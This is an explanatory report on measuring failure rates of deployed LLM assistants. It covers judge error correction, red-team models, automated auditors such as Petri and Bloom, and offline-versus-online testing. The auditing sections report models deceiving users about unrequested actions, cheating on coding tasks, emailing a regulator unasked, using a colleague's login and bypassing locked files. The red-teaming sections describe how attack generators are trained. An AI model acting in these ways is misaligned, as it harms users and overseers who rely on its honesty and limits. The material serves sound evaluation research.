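Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and it flags 5% of conversations. If θ is the true failure rate, the flags consist of 0.90θ from real failures and 0.03(1 − θ) from false alarms. Setting the sum equal to 0.05 and solving gives:

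θ = (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 2.3%

More generally, the true rate is (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and it now appears in language-model papers such as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Of the 5,000 conversations that the shop's judge flags, only about 2,070 are real failures. The judge wrongly flags just 3% of sound conversations, but sound conversations are so common that these false alarms outnumber the real failures.

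The corrected failure rate is very sensitive to the specificity. It would be 3.4% at a specificity of 0.98 and zero at 0.95. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, using a specificity of 0.968 estimated from 94 labelled pairs. A 95% interval for that estimate is about 0.91 to 0.99. The study carried this uncertainty into its results. In the shop's case, the same interval would leave the failure rate anywhere between zero and nearly 5%.

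*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than guessing, because sensitivity and specificity then sum to only slightly more than 1 and the denominator is close to zero.

Human labels may be uncertain too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. A team has to decide whose label counts as correct before it can measure a judge's errors.

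The correction also fails if the system never flags anything, because the formula can then only return zero or less. The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had an automated gate that passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human review confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate didn't use its notes or scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. These were generated test conversations with an unusually high share of difficult situations, so the counts don't describe live traffic. But the same mistake could occur in any product, and a team can check for it by inserting a few known failures and seeing whether they appear in the final count.

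### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the judge to improve an estimate that still rests on human labels. Suppose staff label a random 1,000 conversations and find 25 failures, or 2.5%. The judge flags 5.5% of the same 1,000 but only 5.0% of all conversations, so the sample probably contains slightly more than its share of failures. PPI adjusts the human estimate accordingly:

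estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 2.0% here. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise. For this judge the best value is about 0.4, which gives 2.3%.

The table compares the methods for the shop's judge, at a true failure rate of 2.3% and with 1,000 human labels. It uses the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

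| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.47 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 0.64 points |
| Original PPI | 0.56 points |
| PPI++ | 0.38 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, original PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction. For this judge, however, both are less precise than using the labels alone, because the judge's false alarms add so much noise. PPI++ with the 1,000 labels is about as precise as using 1,550 labels without the judge.

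The gain depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that PPI++ multiplied the effective number of human labels by about 1.5 when the squared correlation was 0.4, and about 2.3 when it was 0.6. Below 0.2, the judge wasn't worth using. The shop's judge agrees with people on 97% of conversations, but its squared correlation is only 0.36.

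Arawjo also warns against running statistical tests on raw judge scores, however well the judge agrees with people, and advises teams to tune the judge on different data from the labels used to correct it. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared. That is too few for rare failures, because if a failure occurs 2.3% of the time, about half of all samples of 30 would contain no examples of it.

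*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested PPI with real human ratings of machine translation systems on six datasets. The researchers repeatedly drew 20 to 200 texts with human scores and another 800 with only automatic scores. With a language model as the only scorer, 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. With PPI, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. These results strongly support PPI, although they come from translation scores rather than rare yes-or-no failures.

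The results for Rogan and Gladen's correction are less encouraging. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. For all seven, human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than the judge's corrected estimate. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was an accurate enough judge for the correction to help.

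The older correction's one advantage is that it still works when the failure rate has changed since people labelled the runs. Suppose the human labels come from a month in which 10% of conversations failed. The judge would have flagged 11.7% of them, an excess of 1.7 points. Original PPI subtracts those 1.7 points from the 5% the judge flagged this month and gets 3.3%, while Rogan and Gladen's formula still gives the correct 2.3%. Lee and colleagues confirm this pattern in simulations.

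It holds only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, which is doubtful if the new failures are harder to spot. Labelling a new random sample every month would remove the need to assume that they have. Both can also differ between two versions of a system, so *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects each version separately. Choosing which items to label by uncertainty needs more care, because most forms of PPI assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Newer versions of PPI relax this assumption.

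### GitHub's secret scanner

GitHub's secret scanning alerts developers to passwords and keys left in their code. In August 2026 GitHub described how it tested its LLM-based tool for removing false positives, which are alerts about strings that only look like secrets.

Developers may dismiss or resolve an alert that is not a false positive because they have replaced the exposed key, consider the risk acceptable, or want to unblock other work. If a team labelled every closed alert as a false positive, it would reward a system for hiding real secrets. GitHub therefore recommends manual review for important or ambiguous groups of cases.

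Hiding a real key can do more harm than raising an unnecessary alert, so GitHub limited how far recall could fall and looked for the largest reduction in false positives within that limit. Its engineers changed one major thing at a time, such as the prompt or the model, and recorded the versions used in each test. They also read samples of the errors and traced each to a likely source, which could be the label itself.

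An LLM judge can reduce how much people have to read. GitHub recommends processing clear, low-risk cases automatically and sending reviewers the cases where the judge's confidence is low, the labels conflict or a mistake would be serious. Reviewers should also check a sample of the high-confidence cases, because the judge may agree with the tested system for the wrong reason. If the team draws that sample at random and records its size, it can use survey weights to estimate the overall error rate from the reviewed cases. Without the weights, the estimate would be too high because hard cases are overrepresented among those reviewed.

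On the offline dataset, the final system removed 95% of the false positives and kept recall within the limit. GitHub treated this as grounds for an online experiment, not as proof that the system would do as well in production. GitHub advises supplementing production-like data with synthetic and public examples, and a dataset built this way may not match the mix of alerts that developers receive. Repeated tuning on the same dataset may also have raised the figure. GitHub doesn't report the dataset's size, the recall limit or the results of the online experiment, so the 95% can't be taken as the reduction that developers saw.

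### Users whose conversations nobody may read

Survey weights can't represent people whose conversations the team isn't allowed to sample. OpenAI's replay study, for example, left out business accounts and anyone who had not let the company use their data. An employee who uploads a contract probably wants different help than someone chatting on a free account does, so the failure rate may well be different for the excluded users.

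Suppose 30% of the shop's conversations come from customers who have opted out, and the failure rate among the rest is 1.6%. The overall rate is also 1.6% if the assistant fails equally often for both groups, but 2.6% if it fails in 5% of the opted-out conversations. Labelling the sample can't distinguish these cases, because the sample excludes customers who opted out.

The shop may still be allowed to collect some measurements for all customers, such as how long conversations last and how many end with a transfer to staff. If opted-out customers are transferred twice as often, their conversations are unlikely to have the same failure rate as the readable ones. The shop can also reweight the readable conversations to match all traffic on these measurements, but this helps only if similar conversations fail equally often whether or not the customer has opted out.

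Privacy rules can also bias a sample towards complaints. Anthropic, for example, limited engineers' access to unreported conversations. Under a similar rule, the shop's staff could easily read the complaints but not the unreported conversations, which contained 62% of the failures.

A team can instead have a judge read private conversations and release only the totals, as Anthropic does in its studies of Claude's use. But without human labels for those conversations, the team has to assume that the judge makes the same errors there as on conversations people can read. That assumption is doubtful, because some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

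Removing names and addresses before anyone reads a conversation keeps more users in the sample, but the changed text may have caused the false alarms OpenAI suspected in its GPT-5.5 forecast.

Deletion rules can also prevent relabelling. If the shop erases conversations after 30 days, staff who revise their criteria in April can't relabel January's runs, so the two months' failure rates are no longer comparable.

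## Generating adversarial cases with a red-team model

A red-team model can write rare or hostile inputs before any customer sends them. A production sample is a poor source of these because it contains only what customers sent while the team was sampling. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 involves a customer who invents a receipt and argues for a refund. The shop's 100,000 monthly conversations would include about two of these, and a random sample of 1,000 would have a 2% chance of containing one. Labelling complaints wouldn't help, because a customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. If the assistant was first allowed to pay refunds this week, the logs may contain no attempts to abuse that power.

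### From a chosen failure to thirty test cases

The team first chooses a failure to look for, here a refund paid on an invented receipt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also advises deciding what the attacker can do, such as whether they can only send messages or can also tamper with what a tool returns.

Next, the team gives the red-team model seeds, which are examples to start from, such as past failures or real runs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests taking runs from a live shadow run so that the tests have a realistic mix of inputs. For example, the shop could cut off 40 disputed-refund conversations just before the assistant's decision and have the red-team model write 50 continuations of each.

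The assistant then handles all 2,000 cases with a simulated refund tool, and a short program checks the tool's record for payments that break the returns policy. Suppose the program finds 180 cases with such payments. Many of these will use the same approach in different words. To remove the repeats, the team can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The team can then group cases with similar lists into clusters and keep one case from each, which leaves 45 in this example.

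Staff read the 45 cases and discard 15. In some, the policy did allow the refund, so the grading rule was wrong. In others, the message quoted an internal stock code that no customer could know. The remaining 30 join the evaluation set as a separate slice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends that every new version pass all such cases before release, and that teams keep searching for more as the model, tools and instructions change.

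The 30 cases don't allow a fair comparison with a candidate, because the team kept only cases that the current system had failed. Replies vary from run to run, so if each case makes the current system fail half the time, an identical copy would pass about 15 of the 30 and look like an improvement. The team should run both versions on the cases again, several times each.

### Half a million questions

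In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind introduced an early version of this loop. Earlier projects had mostly relied on people to write the test cases. Perez and colleagues had a language model write 500,000 questions to start a conversation, put them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a smaller model to flag offensive replies. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the questions (3.7%). More targeted searches found other faults, such as the chatbot sometimes giving out a real hospital's phone number as its own.

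To find failures more often, the researchers trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each question that drew an offensive reply. They also penalized it for departing from the original model's output. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. A stronger penalty produced questions about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human testers.

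The human testers still tended to write a different kind of question. Offensive questions made up 36% of theirs, compared with at most 19% for the trained models and 2.3% for the untrained one. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend using both human testers and red-team models. They also warn that a flawed classifier can raise false alarms, which people can check, or miss a whole type of failure, which is harder to notice.

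### Keeping the generator from repeating itself

A reward for success alone gives the generator nothing extra for finding a second kind of attack. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI addressed this by splitting the task in two. A language model first produces a varied list of goals, each with its own grading question. A second model then learns to write attacks for each goal, making several attempts in a row. Its reward is a product:

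reward = success × similarity to the goal's example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and the difference term only to later ones. Because the terms are multiplied together, a successful attack that copies an earlier one gets a low reward. The brevity term discourages padding, and Beutel and colleagues also think real people are more likely to come up with short attacks.

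Attacks on different goals could still follow the same template, so one version of the method removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and rewards differences in what remains, which is mostly style. The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo on 654 goals. The diversity scores are based on embeddings, and 0 means the attacks are identical.

| How the generator worked | Attacks that succeeded | Diversity | Diversity of style |
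|---|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Varied goals, one attempt per goal in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, reward for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, reward for differing in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

These success rates come from a general moderation tool. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether attacks achieved their assigned goals, the rate was 15% for the single-attempt version and 3% for the multi-attempt versions. The generators had mostly learned to trigger the moderation tool while ignoring the goal. A team looking for one particular failure should expect far fewer useful cases than the table suggests. A generator can also be rewarded for attacks that the grader wrongly counts as successes, which is another reason for people to read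 the results.

### Automated auditors

Many failures appear only in long conversations in which a model uses tools. Petri, open-source software that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for such failures. A researcher briefly describes a situation, and a red-team model, called the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tools. A judge model then scores the transcript for behavior such as deception.

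Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 of these descriptions. In tests with two auditors and three judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it when questioned. The release also added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. The filter and more realistic descriptions together cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%.

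*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) measures one chosen behavior, whereas Petri explores widely. A model analyzes the behavior, writes scenarios for it and acts them out with the tested model. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that score at least 7. To check the tool, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues instructed models to adopt ten odd habits, and Bloom separated these models from unmodified ones in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the unmodified model already had the habit.

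The choice of auditor, the model that plays the user, strongly affected the results. For one habit, the average scores of the modified and unmodified models differed by about six points with most auditors, but by only one point with GPT-5. The number of tests can also be misleading. At Bloom's lower diversity settings, a set of 50 may contain ten scenarios plus four variations of each, which is less informative than 50 separate scenarios.

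Anthropic has since built Bloom into Petri 3.0 and handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

Much of the work in 2026 has tried to make the audits look real. To measure realism, researchers ask a judge which of two transcripts is real, much as OpenAI did when testing its replayed coding tasks. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the audit. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work from. The audits became much harder to recognize, but the tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on its coding tasks about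 as often as before.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticized them and picked the one that looked most like real use. They also ran the tested model inside real coding software. On coding scenarios, that raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by at most about three points for four other models.

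In this study, the more realistic audits found different failures from the ordinary ones. GPT-5.5's worst behavior in ordinary audits was largely drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits never created the extreme situations that provoked it. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often when they were part of routine work, although it had refused blunter versions. Longer audits that used similar computing power uncovered more worrying behavior, but in less realistic conversations.

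### Starting from real sessions

An auditor has less to invent when it continues a real conversation. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 public sessions of people using Claude Code, cut each one partway through, and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. They did this for each combination of three tested models and three situations, making 900 audits in total.

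In the first situation, the user only asked questions, but the models changed files in 6% to 31% of audits. In the second, the model's login failed while a colleague's login was available, and the models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of audits. In the third, a file was locked, and the models bypassed the lock or looked for a way around it in 87% to 94% of audits.

The last figure partly reflects an ambiguity, since a locked file might just have the wrong settings. When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against changing locked files, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro and to 13% for Kimi K3. A human check exposed another ambiguity. The judge counted any edit in response to a question as a failure, but the human reviewer ignored edits to comments and documentation. By the reviewer's standard, only about 55% of the flagged audits in that situation were failures.

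The table compares realism win rates in the three studies. The rows are not directly comparable, because the judges and the real conversations differed.

| Study | Change to the audit | Tested model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Real system prompts, tools and code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Messages revised for realism | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
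| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Messages revised for realism | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Messages revised for realism | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Messages revised for realism | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Lim and Neo | Real session as the opening | Three coding models | 29% | 42% |

The original sessions scored 43% on Lim and Neo's test, so the audits looked almost as real as the sessions they continued. However, the comparison covers only ten sessions, and it favors the audits because the judge saw the real opening as part of each one.

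### Why a success rate is not a prevalence

In tests by Perez and colleagues, the same chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of questions from one generator and over 40% from another. Neither figure estimates how often users would see such replies, because a model wrote the questions. Anthropic gives the same warning about Petri's scores. They depend on how many of Petri's situations could provoke a behavior, and Anthropic describes that number as "largely arbitrary". The scores are meant for comparing models under the same setup.

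A low success rate can mislead too. In some of Lim and Neo's audits, the tested model never came across the colleague's login, so it could not have misused it. Anthropic found that making Petri's situations more realistic also made opportunities for misbehavior less obvious, and some models missed them.

In the shop's search, 180 of 2,000 cases (9%) failed. If one in 50,000 real conversations includes an invented receipt, and those attempts succeed as often as the generated ones, the failure occurs in about 1 in 560,000 conversations. But the shop doesn't know how often customers invent receipts or how often their attempts succeed. Survey weights can't supply either number, because nobody knows how likely a customer is to write each generated message. OpenAI tried to convert scores on difficult prompts into real rates, but the resulting forecasts were weak.

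### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A fixed query may cause a failure on one run in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. They measure p for a modest number of queries and use the ten highest values to predict the highest p in a much larger set.

Their method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the threshold is p = 0.1% for the worst 1% of the shop's test messages and p = 1% for the worst 0.1%, so that −log p falls by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 messages should have p of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

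Rare failures can also become likely across many messages. If message i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure across n messages is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 messages that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, that chance is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used up to 1,000 requests to predict the worst among as many as 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000.

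Both sets of requests came from the same generator, so the experiment involved no distribution shift. The method can therefore predict what would happen if the shop's red-team model wrote 100,000 messages instead of 1,000. To predict what customers will encounter, the shop would have to start from a sample of customers' messages.

### Reweighting rare replies

Measuring a tiny p by repetition takes a lot of runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number by sampling replies from a deliberately less safe copy of the model. They then weight each reply by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. For k sampled replies x, the estimate is:

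estimated p = (1/k) × Σ [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

P(x) is the probability that the original model writes the reply x, Q(x) is the probability that the altered copy writes it, and h(x) is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 otherwise. The team can calculate P(x) and Q(x) because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes.

Suppose one message about an invented receipt leads the shop's assistant to pay a refund once in 10,000 runs. If the team ran the assistant 500 times, it would have only a 5% chance of seeing any failures. Instead, the team samples 500 replies from an altered copy of the assistant. For simplicity, assume that only three replies are possible.

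| Reply | Chance from the assistant | Chance from the altered copy | Weight | Count in 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a full refund | 0.006% | 12% | 0.0005 | 60 |
| Pays a partial refund | 0.004% | 4% | 0.001 | 20 |
| Refuses | 99.99% | 84% | Not needed | 420 |

The altered copy fails in 80 of 500 samples, or 16%. Weighting the failures gives (60 × 0.0005 + 20 × 0.001) / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about a tenth of that. Ordinary sampling would need more than 800,000 runs for the same precision.

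The actual reduction in samples is smaller, because every long reply has its own weight and a few large weights can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The estimate can be too low if the original model fails in a way that the altered copy almost never does. The method needs access to the model's parameters, so a team with only API access can't use it.

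Their tests on small open models also show why a single run can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when the model was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Wording mattered even more. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

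A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of the failure rate in use. Angell and colleagues suggest applying the method to a realistic distribution of ordinary prompts. A team with logs and access to the model could do this by drawing a random sample of production messages, estimating p for each, and averaging the estimates. The average would show how common failures are even when they are too rare to appear in a labelled sample, but only for the kinds of input that customers already send.

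### Improbable inputs and severe failures

Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice". Fixing them may make the product worse for everyone else. Suppose the shop tightens its refund instructions, and invented receipts then succeed 1% of the time instead of 9%. With two attempts a month, this prevents about two undeserved refunds a year. If the new instructions also make the assistant reject 1% of honest disputes, and disputes make up 30% of conversations, it will turn away 300 honest customers every month.

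A rare hostile input can become common once people share it. For example, one jailbreak appeared thousands of times in WildChat. If someone posts a message that gets a refund from a shop's chatbot half the time and 1,000 people copy it, the shop pays about 500 refunds. Some failures are serious enough to matter even once, such as giving a customer's address to their stalker. On a service with a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average.

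Looking unrealistic is also a poor reason to discard a case. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, it tended to pick the harmful ones as the tests. A team that used such a judge to filter its cases would remove some of the hostile inputs it was looking for. A better reason to discard a case is that no user could produce it, as with the message containing the internal stock code.

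The objection is strongest when a team mixes generated cases into its average score. The shop's 30 cases would make up 5.7% of a combined set of 530 questions, although such conversations are only 0.002% of its traffic. Tuning for that score would reward the stricter refund instructions. If the shop reports the 30 cases separately and tests each fix on a random sample of ordinary disputes, it can see how many honest customers the fix would turn away.

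## Randomised tests of whether offline gains reach users

Suppose the shop's LLM judge agrees with its staff on every reply. The team makes two changes to the assistant, each of which raises the pass rate by three percentage points. The first corrects wrong answers about returns deadlines, so fewer customers have to write again. The second adds policy details that the grading criteria require, but this makes the replies so long that customers stop reading them and more write again. Even though the judge graded every reply correctly, the team could not have predicted from the pass rate which change would help customers.

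To find out whether offline gains reach users, a team needs past changes that have both a measured offline gain and an A/B test result.

### Recommendations and search ranking

Companies that recommend and rank products have compared offline gains with randomised test results for years. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of experience at the travel site Booking.com, includes the lesson that model performance differs from business performance. Data Science Central gives the correlation between Booking.com's offline gains and its gains in conversion (the share of visitors who book) as −0.1. One possible reason is that a mature system is already about as useful as it can be, so customers don't notice further gains in accuracy.

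According to Eppo's *machine learning teams are ab experimentation teams*, Airbnb's ranking team compared 20 versions of a model and found only a loose correlation between offline and production results. Most versions looked great offline but had no effect in production. Eppo sells software for A/B tests, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (Raja, Vats and colleagues, 2025) also lists the offline-online gap among the standing problems of recommender systems.

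Some tests have found closer agreement between offline and online gains. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) tested two successive versions of each of two advertising systems. Gains in relevance, as scored by a language model, were associated with gains in clicks and purchases. However, there were only four comparisons, and the association was weaker for the system that chose ads based on people's past behavior.

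### Treating each change as one observation

Schultzberg's post on Spotify's engineering blog, *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, points out that offline tests take hours, while A/B tests often take days or weeks. The paper behind the post, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), works out when a team could safely skip the A/B test.

The unit of analysis is a change to the product, such as a new prompt or a different model. Each change has a true effect on the offline score and a true effect on the online outcome. A large enough A/B test would measure the online effect. The offline score can guide releases only if the offline effect predicts the online effect across changes of the same kind. Medical researchers call this property trial-level surrogacy. A blood marker can lack it even if the marker correlates with survival among patients, because drugs that improve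 the marker may not help anyone live longer.

Comparing a judge's labels with people's labels tests the judge on single replies. Schaeffer and colleagues compared benchmarks with human ratings across whole models, which differ far more than two versions of a prompt do. Neither comparison tests whether user behaviour changes when the offline score changes.

### Release, reject or test

Schultzberg uses a support assistant as the main example. Its offline score is the share of sampled replies that resolve the request correctly under company policy. Its online outcome is the share of requests resolved without a transfer to staff or another message within seven days. For each change, the team measures an offline gain x and follows this rule:

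- Release the change if P(online effect ≤ 0 | x) is at most α.
- Reject it if P(online effect > 0 | x) is at most α.
- Otherwise, run an A/B test.

To calculate these probabilities, Schultzberg assumes that the offline and online effects have a joint normal distribution. In the example, true offline effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and true online effects 0.3 points. The true offline effects explain 60% of the variance in the online ones, and the team measures each new offline gain with a standard error of 1 point. For a measured offline gain of x points, the predicted online effect is 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5) points, and the true online effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22. At x = 2.94 the prediction is 0.28 points, which leaves a 10% chance that the true online effect is zero or negative. With α at 10%, the team releases changes with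 a measured offline gain of at least 2.94 points and rejects those with a measured loss of at least 3.02.

In the live shadow run described earlier, the shop's candidate led by two points with a standard error of 1.1. If the shop's changes followed the same pattern, the candidate would have about a 20% chance of bringing no benefit, so the shop should run an A/B test.

Even with an explained share of 60%, the team still has to A/B test 80% of changes under this rule, because only 14% reach the release threshold and 6% the rejection threshold. A more precise offline test would help, since halving its standard error lowers the release threshold to 2.36 points. Doubling the standard error raises the threshold to 5.18 points.

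The team also has to estimate the relationship from its own past changes. In simulations with α at 5%, the share of harmful releases averaged about 3%. But when the team had only 100 past changes, the share exceeded the 5% limit in a fifth of the simulations. The shop is unlikely to have run even 100 A/B tests on comparable changes.

### How noise hides a real relationship

The simplest measure of the relationship between offline and online effects is the squared correlation between their measured values. This figure is too low because both measurements are noisy.

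In Schultzberg's example, the true offline effects have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so real differences account for 0.8 of the observed variance. The true online effects have a variance of 0.09, and an A/B test with a standard error of 0.3 points adds another 0.09, so only half the observed variance is real. If the two errors are independent, they add scatter but no correlation. The true explained share of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a team might abandon a useful offline score because it seemed to explain only 24% of the variation.

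The team can correct for this if it knows the standard errors. The squared covariance in the example is 0.216. Dividing it by the product of the observed variances gives a squared correlation of 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24. Subtracting the noise variance from each observed variance first gives 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60.

The correction goes wrong if the two errors are correlated, which can happen when a judge scores the same conversations that the A/B test measures. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.5, the corrected share was 98% instead of 60%. The team then released too many changes, and 11.6% of its releases were harmful, above the 10% limit.

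### A judge that is less accurate on one version

A larger test set reduces random noise, but it can't remove a judge's systematic errors. These errors matter less if the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. If a judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones from each version, a real gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7, which is too small but in the right direction.

Now suppose the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good replies. (The 90% and 87% are the judge's sensitivity, here to good replies instead of failures.)

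| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are good | 63% | 65% |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Bad replies that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| Judge's overall pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The judge's pass rate is 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 0.5855 for the current version and 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.5830 for the new one, so the real gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Testing more questions would only make the team more confident in this wrong result.

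Such a difference can arise when the versions use different models, because LLM judges tend to favor text from their own model. Changing a prompt may not cause it, so a score that has predicted the effects of prompt changes well may still be unreliable when the team changes the model.

Staff can look for the problem by labelling replies from both versions, but measuring a three-point difference with a standard error of one point requires about 2,000 good replies from each version, which means labelling about 3,100 from each. With that many labels, staff could compare the versions directly with a standard error of 1.2 points and wouldn't need the judge.

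### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same article. The analysis excluded tests with faulty randomization or too few views, which left 183 pairs of headlines, one from each remaining test.

GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it conveyed what the reader would get. The online outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After correction for noise, the change in rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Noise can't explain why the relationship was so weak, because real differences made up 93% of the variance in the ratings and 74% of the variance in clicks. The release threshold was 134 points, which is impossible to reach on a 100-point scale, so under the rule every change had to go to an A/B test.

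The ratings measured informativeness, though, and a headline may attract clicks because it leaves information out. A score designed to predict clicks might have done better. The test shows that the rule defaults to A/B testing when the link is weak, but it is poor evidence of how well offline scores work for support assistants. It also pooled ten types of headline change, and none had more than 27 examples, which is too few to show whether the ratings worked for any single type.

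### Five support agents at Nubank

Gupta and colleagues report far better results from Nubank. They A/B tested five support agents and found higher customer satisfaction with all of them, measured as the share of customers who would strongly recommend the service minus the share who would not. Self-service is the share of requests resolved without staff.

| Agent | Gain in satisfaction | Gain in self-service | Fall in offline failure rate |
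|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | 37 points | 29 points | About 20–25 points in the best versions |
| Debt management | 40 points | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Credit limits | 4.5 points | 7.5 points | 11 and 15 points on two criteria |
| Card management | 38.3 points | 4.8 points | Not stated |
| Product explanation | 12.3 points | −1.5 points | Not stated |

The paper also reports a strong correlation between offline and online gains, and concludes that offline evaluation "reliably predicts production impact". The correlation comes only from the card-delivery agent, using a baseline and ten later versions, and the paper charts it without giving a coefficient. The best two versions cut the offline failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by about 37, while a version with almost no offline improvement left satisfaction almost unchanged.

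Nubank used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions before its A/B tests. Removing low scorers usually makes a raw correlation look weaker, so the filtering probably doesn't explain the strong pattern. But nobody knows how customers would have reacted to the rejected versions, and some customers might have liked one.

The versions also differed in much more than wording. The baseline could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff. Later versions could also track a delivery and order a replacement card, which would probably both reduce offline failures and please customers. They transferred frustrated customers to staff early too, but early transfers can't be the main reason for the higher satisfaction, because self-service also rose.

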